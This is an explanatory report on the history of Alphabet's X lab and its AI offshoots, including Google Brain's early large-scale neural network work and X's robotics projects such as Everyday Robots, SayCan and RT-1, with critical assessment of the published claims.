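# X, the moonshot factory, in the history of Google's AI organization

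## What X is and how projects leave it

X is a research laboratory in Mountain View, California. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, set it up in 2010 to look for large new businesses in risky technology, and it was called Google X until 2015. Its staff work on what X calls moonshots, such as self-driving cars or drones that deliver groceries, and they abandon nearly all of them. The few that survive leave the laboratory, which X calls graduation. The self-driving car company Waymo began at X, and so did Google Brain, a team devoted to deep learning. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers to learn useful features from data, so engineers don't have to supply them.

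### Why Page and Brin wanted a separate laboratory

Astro Teller, who runs X as its Captain of Moonshots, described its founding in *The Moonshot Mindset with Adam Savage and Sergey Brin* (2026), an episode of X's own podcast. As Teller remembers it, Page and Brin wanted from early on to do more than organize the world's information, and they believed that companies become rigid as they grow unless someone works to prevent it. They wanted part of Google to look for new problems instead of working on its current ones.

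The self-driving car project gave Google's founders a reason to build X. Sebastian Thrun, a Stanford roboticist whose team had won a US government race for driverless vehicles in 2005, had started the project with a couple of people. It had no obvious place in a company that sold search advertising, which Teller calls part of the founders' "excuse". They asked Thrun to co-found a laboratory, and he brought in Teller as second in command. About two years later, Thrun left to start Udacity, an online education company, and Teller took over.

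Teller's own model was Los Alamos, where the US government isolated exceptional people to work fast on one thing. He grew up on family stories about it, as the grandson of Edward Teller, the physicist behind the hydrogen bomb. All this is the recollection of X's own head, sixteen years later, though he includes a detail that someone promoting X might have left out. The car project was already under way when X began, so X gave it a home but did not originate it.

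### Google, Alphabet and the AI units

In August 2015 Page and Brin put Google under a new parent company, Alphabet. According to Higginbotham (2015), in *Google will become part of a collection of companies called Alphabet*, Google kept search, advertising, Maps, YouTube, Android and the cloud infrastructure, while units unrelated to the search business were to be placed alongside Google under Alphabet. Google X was renamed X. In the timeline on its website, X describes itself from then on as a separate division within Alphabet, with the job of generating new businesses for the parent company.

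Alphabet's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it files with US regulators, lists X among its Other Bets, the group for businesses outside Google. But Google called X "a division of Google LLC" in its certification under the Data Privacy Framework, a scheme for companies that receive personal data from Europe, as that document stood in April 2024. Both can be true, because Alphabet can report a laboratory's results outside Google even though Google is the legal entity that contains it. The Other Bets had likewise technically remained Google subsidiaries for nearly two years after the reorganization, according to 9to5Google's 2017 article *Waymo & Other Bets to legally become Alphabet subsidiaries*. A project that moves "from X to Google" therefore gets new managers and a new budget, but not necessarily a new legal owner.

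The rest of this report refers to several Google AI units. Google Research is the company's general research organization. Google Brain was a deep learning team that started at X in 2011 and later moved into Google Research. DeepMind was an independent AI company in London until Google bought it in 2014. In April 2023, Google combined Brain and DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. Its leadership has since changed. SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026) reported that Dean, a founder of Brain, was leaving and that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, was moving to a more senior role.

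### From idea to project, or more often not

X calls an idea a moonshot only if it addresses a huge problem, proposes a radical solution, and relies on a breakthrough technology that might make the solution possible. Loon, for example, aimed to bring internet access to remote places. Its radical solution was a network of balloons drifting on stratospheric winds, and its breakthrough technology was a way to steer them by changing their altitude.

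The test is meant to exclude sensible proposals. According to StrictlyVC, a venture capital newsletter, Teller believes that an idea that sounds reasonable is by definition not a moonshot, though it may be a good idea for someone else. Many unreasonable ideas still pass the test, so X does most of the selecting afterwards, when a team looks for reasons each idea would fail.

X's rule for this stage is to work on the riskiest part first. Teller found that staff resisted the rule when he stated it plainly, so he made up an example in which a team has to get a monkey to stand on a ten-foot pedestal and recite Shakespeare. A team that builds the pedestal first will feel half done but has made no real progress, because anyone can build a pedestal and the only doubt is whether a monkey can learn the lines. If it can't, the money spent on the pedestal is wasted. People at X now say "this is the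 monkey" in meetings to mean the part that could make the project fail. By X's account, the Loon team tried to prove that balloon internet was impossible and couldn't.

Tackling the risk also costs money, and Teller wants teams to spend the right amount. He told the team behind Wing, X's delivery drone project, to crash five aircraft soon. Constant crashes would have been ruinously expensive, but avoiding every crash would have slowed the team so much that it also wasted Alphabet's money.

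For the first two or three years, Teller says, nobody at X used the word "techno-economics", which means the study of what a technology would cost and earn at scale. Now, he says, a day without hearing it would be odd. His example is energy. Electricity is a commodity, so a new generator's success depends on its levelized cost, which is the lifetime cost of a plant divided by the electricity it produces. Teller wants the question raised in the first conversation about a project rather than in year five, even if nobody knows the answer yet. In 2014, X dropped Calcifer, a project to carry freight by lighter-than-air craft, because prototypes would be expensive and the expected impact was small.

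X kills most of its ideas, as it did Calcifer. In *The Moonshot Mindset with Adam Savage and Sergey Brin*, Teller says X has started and killed about 2,000 in 16 years, or roughly 125 a year. That figure probably counts ideas more than projects in the ordinary sense, since X's timeline mentions only hundreds of projects in the first ten years. In *Bringing Moonshots to Market*, Teller (2026) says X evaluates hundreds of ideas a year and hopes for a few world-changing results a decade.

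X keeps its abandoned ideas in a searchable archive. A team that wants to use ultrasound can look up dozens of earlier attempts involving it and see why each one stopped. Teller calls this reuse "moonshot compost" and mentions a meeting that same day in which a quarter of a new proposal turned out to be something X had killed a year before.

Nearly all the evidence that X follows its own rules comes from Teller, and some of the larger projects fit those rules poorly. X may drop early ideas quickly, but it has been much slower to end projects that have staff, hardware and a public name. Makani, a company developing kites that generate electricity from wind, joined X in 2013, and its development lasted 13 years in all. Alphabet shut it down in 2020, after good technical progress, because the path to market looked longer and riskier than it had hoped. That is a question of cost, which Teller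 says should come first in a commodity business such as electricity. Loon ran for about a decade before Alphabet closed it in 2021.

### Why Teller rejects the word "incubator"

Outsiders often call X an incubator, an organization that helps young companies get started. Scientific American's *Google Will No Longer Build Driverless Cars* used the phrase "startup incubator" in the week Page announced Alphabet. Teller objects to the word because it suggests that employees owe their loyalty to their project rather than to X. In his example, someone who comes to X to work on a teleporter is on X's team. X wants to solve as many big problems as it can per dollar, so an employee who fights to keep a doubtful teleporter alive is working against the laboratory. Teller asks teams to tell him whether their idea is a once-in-a-generation opportunity, and he accepts no as an answer.

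X and an ordinary incubator create different incentives. A startup founder in an incubator has strong reason to keep going, while an engineer at X can, at least in principle, drop one idea and take up another. In its timeline, however, X denies being an incubator but also claims to have "incubated" hundreds of projects. Teller's distinction between X and an incubator holds best for the early stage. Once a team has passed the tests and X is helping it find money, a board and customers, X is doing much the same work as an incubator.

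### Four ways out

A project can leave X for Google, become a separate company under Alphabet, pass into outside ownership, or close. The dates for Wing and Taara below come from X's *Press* page.

| Route | Example | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Into Google | AIDA, AI tools for writing code | Summer 2022 |
| Separate Alphabet company | Wing, delivery drones | July 2018 |
| Outside ownership | Taara, internet links over beams of light | March 2025 |
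| Closure | Calcifer, freight by lighter-than-air craft | 2014 |

Projects that leave X often change status again later. Chronicle, which used machine learning to find signs of attack in large volumes of security data, left X in 2018 as a separate Alphabet company. It became part of Google Cloud in 2019, and by April 2024 Google was listing Chronicle LLC among its own subsidiaries in its data privacy certification. Intrinsic, an industrial robot software company, took a similar path, leaving X in 2021 and joining Google in 2026. Verily, the health company that grew out of X's work on a smart contact lens, began as an Alphabet company, but Alphabet now holds only a minority stake in it.

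AIDA, which has gone by several names, began in 2018, when a small team at X started exploring whether software could write and rewrite itself. The team wanted to spare programmers dull work such as fixing bugs and updating old code. It spent four years on prototypes and then moved to Google, according to X's *AIDA* page. At Google's developer conference in May 2023, the team launched Codey, a model that generates code, along with an assistant for Android developers and other tools. In its timeline, X calls the whole project "Codey".

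The press called the project Pitchfork. In November 2022 Business Insider, in a report that Slashdot quoted, described Pitchfork as a secret project that had begun at X and moved that summer to Google Labs, the company's group for long-term bets. There it joined a new AI Developer Assistance team under Olivia Hatalsky, who had run it at X. According to an internal description, the system would learn different programming styles and write and rewrite code by itself. The Decoder's *Google looks into AI for code* added that Pitchfork was meant to act more autonomously than existing coding tools such as Microsoft's Copilot. Neither X nor Business Insider states that Pitchfork and AIDA are the same project, but they almost certainly are, because the move falls in the same year, the initials fit the team's name, and the slogan about teaching code to write and rewrite itself is identical. X dates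 the graduation to 2023, when the products came out, but the team had left the year before.

X says the team laid the technical foundations at the laboratory and made the products at Google. It is unclear how much of the prototype survived in Codey.

### Outside money and the laboratory today

In January 2024 X laid off dozens of people, mostly support staff, and began looking for outside investors to fund projects leaving the lab. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's Moonshot X lab cuts staff, turns to outside investors* drew on an email from Teller to employees and on unnamed people with knowledge of the plans. Alphabet could take on only a limited number of Other Bets, so teams that were ready to leave X had to wait for a place or become independent. Some teams had explored raising outside money before, and Alphabet's leadership had raised concerns. Alphabet was also cutting costs across the company,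 and X was under pressure to produce profitable businesses. Bloomberg counted few that had lasted. Bloomberg's *Google's Ambitious Moonshot Lab Comes Back to Earth* (2024) also cited ChatGPT's popularity as a reason for Google to turn away from long shots.

Teller explains the change differently. He writes that several projects had solved their main technical problems by 2024, but they served particular industries and made little sense as parts of Google or Alphabet. He names Tidal, which uses underwater cameras and machine learning to help fish farmers. His explanation is plausible and doesn't contradict Bloomberg, but his email at the time promised "lean teams and capital efficiency", so money evidently mattered more than his later account suggests. Some projects had also left X to become independent of Alphabet before 2024. Dandelion, a home geothermal heating company, did so in 2017,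 and Malta, which stores energy in molten salt, followed in 2018. In 2024, X made this a regular route and had an investor ready to back the projects that took it.

That investor is Series X Capital, an independent venture fund led by Gideon Yu, a former finance chief of YouTube and Facebook. By June 2024, Yu was seeking about $500 million, though many details were still undecided, according to Bloomberg's *Former YouTube CFO seeks $500 Million fund linked with Google lab* (2024). The fund launched that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google-Linked VC Fund Series X Aims to Raise Over $500 Million* (2025), and by May 2025 it had raised hundreds of millions and expected to pass its target. X did not publish its own announcement until August 2026, which has caused some confusion about the launch date. By then the fund had backed Taara, Chorus (AI for supply chains) and Anori (AI for housing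 and development), and had led an investment round in Verily.

X gives the Series X fund the first outside look at its projects, and the fund invests in nothing else. Alphabet keeps a significant stake in each company. Because the fund can't invest elsewhere, it is a weaker check on quality than an open market would be, though it has brought in other investors from the relevant industries.

Many of the projects still inside X apply AI to a particular physical problem. Tapestry makes software for planning and inspecting electricity grids, and grid planners in Chile use it to plan national transmission. Bellwether uses satellite and other geographic data to forecast wildfire risk up to five years ahead. A project X announced in November 2024 uses special cameras and machine learning to tell plastics apart by their chemistry, so recyclers can sort them. Alphabet develops frontier models centrally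 rather than in X, and reports part of that research separately from both Google and the Other Bets.

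## Google Brain, from X to Google DeepMind

Google Brain spent less than two years at X before moving to Google in 2012, ten years before the AIDA team made the same move. It began with Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who worked at X part-time while keeping his university post. Ng wanted to train much larger neural networks than researchers were used to. A neural network consists of simple computing units, called neurons, and connections between them whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Dean and Ng (2012) reported in *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.* that most networks of the time had 1 to 10 million connections, and they suspected that far larger ones would be much more accurate.

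### How the team formed

Jeff Dean, Ng's co-author, was one of Google's most senior engineers and had helped design the software that spreads a computing job over thousands of machines. He had been interested in training neural networks this way since writing his undergraduate thesis about it in 1990. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, he recalled thinking that 32 processors would be enough, when he really needed about a million times more computing power.

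Dean and Ng ran into each other in one of Google's small kitchens. According to TeamDay's *Jeff Dean*, a summary of one of Dean's talks, Ng mentioned that his Stanford students were getting good results on speech with neural networks, and Dean replied that they should train really big ones. The summary dates this meeting to 2012, which must be wrong, because the first version of the team's best-known paper dates from December 2011. In Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, another podcast interview, Dean said he started on neural networks at Google in late 2011. In *Building More Intelligent Computer Systems with Large-Scale Deep Learning*, Dean (2015) said the work had started three years earlier, which would be early 2012, but he was probably rounding.

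Accounts also differ on who founded the team. X calls Ng "the founder of Google Brain" in its listing for the Moonshot Podcast episode *Andrew Ng on Deep Learning and Google Brain* (2025). Lex Fridman introduces him as a co-founder in the *Andrew Ng* episode of his podcast, and the website History of Information names Ng, Dean and Greg Corrado as the founders. The evidence better supports three founders. Corrado was a Google researcher who co-wrote both of the team's first big papers with Dean and Ng. X has a reason to prefer a single founder, since Ng came to Google through X, while Dean and Corrado already worked at Google. The first intern Ng recruited, Quoc Le, had worked with him at Stanford and went on to lead the experiments that made the team famous.

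X gave these people a home and permission to spend heavily on an uncertain idea, and it presumably paid the early bills. *Brain*, X's page about the project, describes this as "space and time to develop and prove out" the technology. Google supplied almost everything else. It employed Dean and Corrado, housed the processors in its data centers, and owned YouTube, the source of the training images. X's leadership appears once in the technical record, in *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks* (2012), where Dean, Corrado and colleagues thanked Sebastian Thrun, X's co-founder, for advice and support.

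### DistBelief, the first training system

Google's data centers had only ordinary processors at the time, Dean told the Dwarkesh Podcast. Other researchers were already training networks on graphics processors, or GPUs, which do the necessary arithmetic much faster. But a GPU then had less than six gigabytes of memory and gave little advantage when the network didn't fit in that memory. The team instead wrote DistBelief, software that let thousands of ordinary machines train one network. They chose the name partly because people didn't believe the software would work, according to TeamDay.

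DistBelief can split one network across several machines. Each machine computes the outputs of its own neurons and sends an output to another machine only if a neuron there uses it. This suits image networks in which each neuron takes its input from a small patch of the picture, because few connections run between machines. Dean and colleagues ran an image network with 1.7 billion weights more than 12 times as fast on 81 machines as on one. Their speech network had 42 million weights and connected every neuron to all those in the next layer. It ran fastest on eight machines, at 2.2 times the speed of one. Adding more machines slowed it down because of the traffic between them.

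DistBelief also runs many copies of the network at once, each on its own share of the training data. The copies combine their results through parameter servers, machines that hold the current weights. With a billion weights, for example, ten servers could hold 100 million each. A copy fetches the weights, works through a small batch of examples, and calculates each weight's gradient, the rate at which the network's error grows as that weight increases. It sends the gradients to the servers, which multiply each one by a small number called the learning rate and subtract the result from the weight.

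The copies don't wait for each other, so some gradients arrive late. Suppose there is one weight, and the error is its square. The best value is then 0, and the gradient is twice the weight. The weight starts at 1.00 and the learning rate is 0.1. Copies A and B both fetch 1.00 and calculate a gradient of 2.0. A finishes first, and the server lowers the weight to 1.00 − 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.80. B's gradient is now out of date, but the server applies it anyway and gets 0.60. If B had waited for A, it would have calculated a gradient of 1.6, and the weight would be 0.64. The late update still moved the weight in the right direction, and neither copy had to wait.

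With more copies, the errors can add up. If twenty copies start from 1.00 and each sends a gradient of 2.0, the server drives the weight to −3.00, which is farther from 0 than it started. The team limited this problem with Adagrad, an existing method that gives each weight its own learning rate. The rate is a constant divided by the square root of the sum of that weight's squared gradients so far, so it shrinks as gradients accumulate. With a constant of 0.1, the same twenty updates would leave the weight at about 0.24. The team also trained a single copy for a while before starting the others. Dean and colleagues admitted that there was little theory to show that such loose coordination was safe for deep networks, but they found it remarkably effective. It also made hardware failures less disruptive, because a broken machine stopped only one copy while the others kept training.

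DistBelief trained the speech network to the same accuracy as a GPU in less than a tenth of the time. DistBelief ran on a large cluster and was compared with a single GPU, so the speedup reflects the size of Google's data centers more than the efficiency of the method.

### The cat experiment

Some neuroscientists had conjectured that the brain contains neurons specific to one kind of object, such as faces. The team wanted to know whether a network could develop such neurons from unlabeled images. For *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), Le, Ranzato and colleagues took one frame, at 200 by 200 pixels, from each of 10 million YouTube videos. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores. Five copies of the network ran at once, each spread over 169 machines.

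The researchers trained the network to encode each image and then reconstruct it, with a penalty that favored few active neurons. Afterwards, they searched for neurons that happened to respond to particular things. They showed the network 37,000 labeled images, 13,026 of them faces, and measured how well each neuron's output separated the faces from everything else. The best neuron was right 81.7% of the time, and the best neuron in a similar test with cat faces was right 74.8% of the time.

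These figures are less impressive next to their baselines. Most of the test images contained no face, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 64.8%. The cat test used the same proportions, so the cat detector beat that baseline by ten percentage points. Le and colleagues also picked the best neuron using the same images on which they scored it. This inflated the result, but not by much, because the same search through an untrained network found a best cat neuron that scored only 66%.

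Markoff (2012) reported in the New York Times article *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* that the network had taught itself to recognize cats, and quoted Dean as saying that it "basically invented the concept of a cat". That overstates the result, because one neuron responded more to cat faces than to other images, and the researchers needed labeled pictures to find it. The result also depended on what was in the videos. When the team removed the frames with faces and trained the network again, the best face neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best of 100,000 simple filters cut from the training images.

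The team fed the network random frames, not the cat thumbnails described on X's page about the project. The result is interesting only because nobody had picked out the cats. X also presents the experiment as a demonstration that artificial networks mirror a key theory of the brain. Ng was much more careful at the time, calling the comparison between weights and the brain's synapses "loose and frankly awful". The paper puts the human visual cortex at a million times the size of the network.

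Le and colleagues also took a network that had already learned from unlabeled images and trained it further on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They used half of a set of about 14 million photographs in 22,000 categories. On the other half, the network chose the right category 15.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier system, a relative improvement of 70%. Dean and Ng credited the vast supply of unlabeled data. But the same network reached 13.6% when the team trained it on the labeled photographs alone, so about two thirds of the gain came without unlabeled images. The unlabeled images helped more on an older version of ImageNet with 10,000 categories, where they raised accuracy from 16.1%, just under the previous record of 16.7%, to 19.2%.

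Dean concluded that Google should keep making networks bigger. Ng wasn't sure size would be enough, and told Markoff that "we still don't quite have the right algorithm yet".

### Three machines instead of a thousand

Ng soon helped show that the cat experiment could be run without a Google data center. He was part of a group from Stanford and the chip company Nvidia that repeated it on three machines in a couple of days, as described in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* (Coates, Huval and colleagues, 2013). Each machine had four GPUs, and the group linked the machines with the kind of fast connections that supercomputers use. The Register's *Google Brain king slashes cost of AI gear* (2013) described Ng as a former visiting scholar at X, so he had left by then.

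The Stanford network had 1.8 billion weights. Stanford also trained one with 11.2 billion weights on 16 machines, but it did worse. The table gives the accuracy of the best neuron in each network. The two groups used somewhat different test images, so small differences between Google's results and Stanford's mean little.

| Object | Always answering "no" | Google, 1 billion weights | Stanford, 1.8 billion | Stanford, 11.2 billion |
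|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | about 65% | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Human bodies | about 65% | 76.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | about 65% | 74.8% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

Coates and colleagues wrote that they hadn't yet found a combination of algorithm and design that made good use of the extra size, which supports Ng's doubts. Their work also suggests that DistBelief's hardware advantage was brief, since within about eighteen months of the first cat paper, a university group could train networks of the same scale on equipment anyone could buy.

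### Out of X and into Google's products

Google's scientists told Markoff in June 2012 that the project had already moved from X to the division that housed the search business. X dates the move to late 2012. Markoff's account is more reliable on when the work moved because he was writing at the time, though X may be dating a later formal step. If Dean started in late 2011, he had spent well under a year on the project by June 2012.

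X says Brain left because the team was ready to apply its work across Google's products. This is plausible, since Brain had no product of its own to sell. It offered a way to improve services that Google already ran, and the engineers and data for those services were outside X.

Speech recognition was the first application. Dean and colleagues had tested DistBelief on a network for a commercial speech service, and in June 2012 Dean and Ng were working with other Google groups on speech and language. According to Dean, dozens of groups at Google had used the team's software by early 2015, for tasks including translation, image recognition and predicting which ads people would click. X says Brain's technology also contributed to photo search and YouTube's video recommendations.

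### Two AI laboratories become one

In March 2013 Google also hired Geoffrey Hinton, a leading deep learning researcher, and acquired his company DNNresearch, according to History of Information. Hinton had set up the company with Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. The three had trained a network on labeled photographs using GPUs, and Coates and colleagues counted it among the best at recognizing objects. Hinton already knew the Brain team, and Ng remembers him as probably its third intern.

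Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind had never been part of X or Brain, and it kept its own leadership in London, so Google had two large AI laboratories for nine years.

In 2015 Brain released TensorFlow, its successor to DistBelief, as free software for building and training neural networks. In 2017 researchers at Brain and elsewhere in Google introduced the Transformer, a network design in which each word of a text can draw directly on the others. It became the standard design for large language models. Noam Shazeer, one of its inventors, had left Google and returned in 2012 to join Brain. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he was visiting his wife for lunch and happened to sit down next to Dean and the early team.

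By the early 2020s, Google's AI work was split among several groups. Brain was building language models, and other groups in Brain and Google Research were building multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. DeepMind had its own models, such as Chinchilla and Flamingo. Dean told Latent Space that he wrote a one-page memo calling this stupid because it divided Google's computers and best people. He proposed a single effort to train one multimodal model. He said this was the origin of Gemini, a name he chose partly because the two organizations were like twins coming together. In April 2023, Google merged Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind.

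In the same interview, Shawn Wang asked Dean about a former OpenAI executive's criticism that Google gave everyone a quota of computing time, while OpenAI had been willing to bet everything on one project. Dean said he somewhat agreed. Brain had become known for using 16,000 cores on one network, but it later divided its computers among many projects.

The leadership formed in the merger lasted a little over three years. On August 5, 2026, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, Fortune). Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini, but not the title of chief executive. He reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google. When the change was made, Google's next flagship model,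 Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months behind schedule, and Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, had left for OpenAI.

In the same reshuffle, Dean and Le announced that they were leaving with Sanjay Ghemawat, Dean's longtime programming partner, and Oriol Vinyals, another Google researcher, to found Discovery Loop. The company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Alphabet is a founding investor and agreed to supply cloud computing. Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company would leave the team freer to make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest.

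## Robots and self-driving cars

Unlike Brain, Google's robot work began inside Google. It moved to X when it ran into trouble and returned to Google seven years later.

### The companies Andy Rubin bought

Andy Rubin, who had led the development of Google's phone operating system, Android, turned to robots in 2013 and began buying companies. In early December, Robohub (2013) listed seven: Schaft, Industrial Perception, Meka, Redwood Robotics, Holomni, Bot & Dolly and Autofuss. Google also bought Boston Dynamics, which built the four-legged BigDog and the humanoid Atlas, before the end of the year. Hans Peter Brøndmo, who later took charge of what remained of the robotics effort, counts nine companies in his Wired essay, *Inside Google's 7-Year Mission to Give AI a Robot Body* (2024). The purchases brought Google about 300 engineers, according to 9to5Google's *Alphabet's X details ML-heavy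 robotics efforts, chance to solve 'humanity's big problems'*.

Rubin talked about manufacturing and logistics, but he left Google in October 2014, before the companies had a common product. The New York Times' *Alphabet Shakes Up Its Robotics Division* (2016) described low morale and a lack of leadership after his departure. In late 2015 Alphabet dissolved the robot group, known internally as Replicant, and assigned its employees to X.

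Boston Dynamics stayed out of X. Alphabet wanted to sell the company because of internal disagreements about its direction and doubts that robots would make money, according to Fox Business' *Alphabet Is Ending Its Robotics Program*. In 2017, before X settled on a wheeled robot, Alphabet agreed to sell its two best-known makers of walking robots, Boston Dynamics and Schaft, to SoftBank, the Japanese technology group.

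### A robot that learns

Brøndmo joined X in January 2016 to work out what to do with the people and technology Rubin had left behind. He and Astro Teller fitted the answer to X's formula of a huge problem, a breakthrough technology and a radical solution. The problem was a shortage of workers in aging societies, the technology was AI, and the solution was an autonomous robot that could help people with everyday tasks. Brøndmo expected this to take a long time and probably cost billions of dollars. In *Inside Robotics at X*, Brøndmo (2017) argued that films had given people the wrong idea of robots, which he saw as tools rather than friendly humanoids.

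The project became Everyday Robots. Its robot had a wheeled base, cameras in its head, and one arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. Factory robots repeat movements programmed for a fixed setting, but an office changes from hour to hour. The team therefore wanted robots to learn from human demonstrations, other robots' experience and simulation, as X's *Everyday Robots* describes.

Training physical robots was slow. In passages quoted by Slashdot's *What a Google Exec Learned After 7 Years*, Brøndmo recalled that seven robots spent months learning to pick up objects such as a rubber duckling. The team built a simulator in Google's data centers and in 2021 ran more than 240 million simulated robots. More than 100 physical robots eventually worked in Google's offices, where they wiped cafeteria tables, sorted trash and checked conference rooms.

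The team disagreed about how much of a robot's behavior should be learned. Larry Page favored end-to-end learning, in which one network turns a general instruction and camera images into the robot's movements. The alternative was to combine learned parts with traditional programming. Brøndmo came to think that end-to-end learning for anything beyond narrow tasks would need data from "many, many thousands, maybe even millions of robots". He expects useful robots to rely on some traditional programming for a long time.

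### SayCan: a language model proposes, the robot checks

Everyday Robots also gave Google's AI researchers a fleet of robots to experiment on. One experiment, described in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), introduced SayCan, which restricts a large language model to a list of skills the robot has learned, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the sponge". Without this restriction, a model asked for help with a spilled drink might suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if the robot has none and couldn't use one.

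SayCan gives every skill two scores. The first is the language model's estimate of how likely the skill's description is as the next step in carrying out the request. The second, called an affordance, is an estimate of whether the robot can complete the skill from where it is now. SayCan multiplies the two scores and runs the skill with the highest product.

For picking things up, the affordance comes from a network trained by reinforcement learning, which means it learns from rewards. The reward was 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so the network's output roughly tracks the chance of success. The researchers found that this output was usually about 0.2 when a pick-up was impossible and 0.5 when it would work. They rescaled it by subtracting 0.2, dividing by 0.3 and limiting the result to between 0 and 1.

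Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" while the robot is across the room from the sponge, with a cola can in front of it. The network's raw output for picking up the sponge is 0.23, which gives an affordance of (0.23 − 0.20) / 0.30 = 0.10. The scores in this example are invented, except for the affordance of 0.10 that SayCan always gives "done".

| Skill | Language model's score | Affordance | Product |
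|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Pick up the cola can | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Done | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

The language model's scores alone would select "pick up the sponge" while the sponge is out of reach, and the affordances alone don't separate "find a sponge" from "pick up the can". Multiplying the two selects "find a sponge". SayCan then adds that step to the language model's input and scores every skill again. With the sponge now in view, the raw output for "pick up the sponge" might rise to 0.44 and its affordance to 0.80. If the language model gives that skill 0.60, the product is 0.48 and the robot reaches for the sponge. The process repeats until "done" has the highest score.

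To train the skills, people using virtual reality controllers guided 10 robots through 68,000 demonstrations over 11 months. The robots also made 276,000 attempts on their own, but only 12,000 of those were good enough to add to the training data.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, it chose a valid plan for 84% and carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen, it planned almost as well, at 81%, but carried out only 60%. The robot's physical skills were the main limit. In a smaller test with drawers, SayCan planned all 21 requests correctly, but the robot completed only a third of them.

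In the mock kitchen, affordances raised the share of instructions planned correctly from 67% to 84%, which roughly halved the errors. The paper's introduction overstates this effect on planning when it claims that affordances nearly doubled performance. The choice of language model mattered about as much. When the researchers replaced PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, with an older and smaller one called FLAN, the share of correct plans fell to 70%. Better language models could therefore improve a robot without any change to its body, which gave Google's AI groups a reason to care about robotics.

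### RT-1: one network for hundreds of tasks

SayCan chose among skills but did not move the arm itself. In *RT-1*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained a single network to move the arm for hundreds of instructions. They used 13 robots over 17 months to collect about 130,000 human demonstrations, each of one task, or about 20 a day per robot. This rate helps explain Brøndmo's later estimate of how many robots end-to-end learning would need.

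RT-1 takes the six most recent camera images and a written instruction. It outputs 11 numbers for the next movement, covering the arm, the gripper, the base and whether to stop. For each number the network chooses one of 256 values, much as a language model chooses the next word from a fixed vocabulary. It does this three times a second. A larger network would have been too slow, so RT-1 has only 35 million weights.

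The researchers compared RT-1 with Gato, a general-purpose network from DeepMind, and BC-Z, an earlier Google robot network. They retrained both on RT-1's data and shrank Gato so it could run fast enough. The table gives success rates.

| Network | Familiar instructions | New instructions | Distracting objects | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gato | 65% | 52% | 43% | 35% |
| BC-Z | 72% | 19% | 47% | 41% |
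| RT-1 | 97% | 76% | 83% | 59% |

Brohan and colleagues write that RT-1 performs more than 700 instructions with 97% success. It was trained on 744 instructions, but the 97% figure comes from a test of just over 200. The team tested only 21 new instructions, which recombined objects and actions from the training data. RT-1 could not produce a kind of movement that was absent from its training demonstrations.

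Variety in the data mattered more than volume. Average success in unfamiliar conditions fell from 73% to 54% when the researchers removed a quarter of the tasks but only 3% of the episodes, and to 50% when they removed about half the episodes but kept every task.

RT-1 could also learn from another robot's data. The team added 209,000 successful grasps by industrial arms from Kuka, a German manufacturer, to the training data. The Everyday Robots machine then succeeded at 39% of tasks that involved picking objects out of a bin, up from 22%. A network trained on the Kuka data alone scored zero on the same robot, so the Kuka data helped only when combined with the robot's own.

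X's Everyday Robots supplied the machines, and for SayCan the simulator too, but Google's researchers designed most of the AI. Five of SayCan's 45 authors belonged to Everyday Robots, and only one of RT-1's 51 did. Nearly all the others worked in Robotics at Google, a research team outside X.

### Research project or product?

Alphabet ended Everyday Robots in January 2023, as it laid off about 12,000 people, 6% of its workforce. Brøndmo says that Google cited overall costs and that everyone involved was shocked. The project had grown to more than 200 employees, and outside experts estimated that each robot cost tens of thousands of dollars. Alphabet's Other Bets had lost about $6.1 billion the year before. The news became public a month later, and Morris (2023) reported in *Alphabet's layoffs include robots that cleaned its cafeteria* that the shutdown affected more than 100 robots.

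A former employee said the project had struggled from its earliest days over whether to do advanced research or bring a product to market. This person did not think progress was lacking, and thought a useful product was possible within five years with the right focus. Brøndmo emphasized patience more, writing that the work was a moonshot because such complex systems needed more time than venture investors usually allow. Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* (2024) repeated his point.

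*How to Pick a Problem*, an essay written after the layoffs by the former engineering lead of the project's product group, argues for solving customers' problems early. The team had expected grasping to be the hard part of sorting trash and built a lab space to measure it. In real offices, people had already put about 95% of the trash in the right place, so the hard part was finding the rest. A robot might check 200 items, 10 of them in the wrong bin, and judge each one correctly nine times in ten. It would fix 9 mistakes but move 19 items that were already right, leaving 20 in the wrong bin instead of 10.

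Reliability was also slow to measure. With several robots wiping more than 100 tables a day in four cafes, the team still needed a week or two to tell whether a change had helped. The essay warns against starting with home robots, because homes vary so much and buyers won't pay enough. It recommends commercial buildings, where a robot can take over the most repetitive third of a team's work and leave the rest to people.

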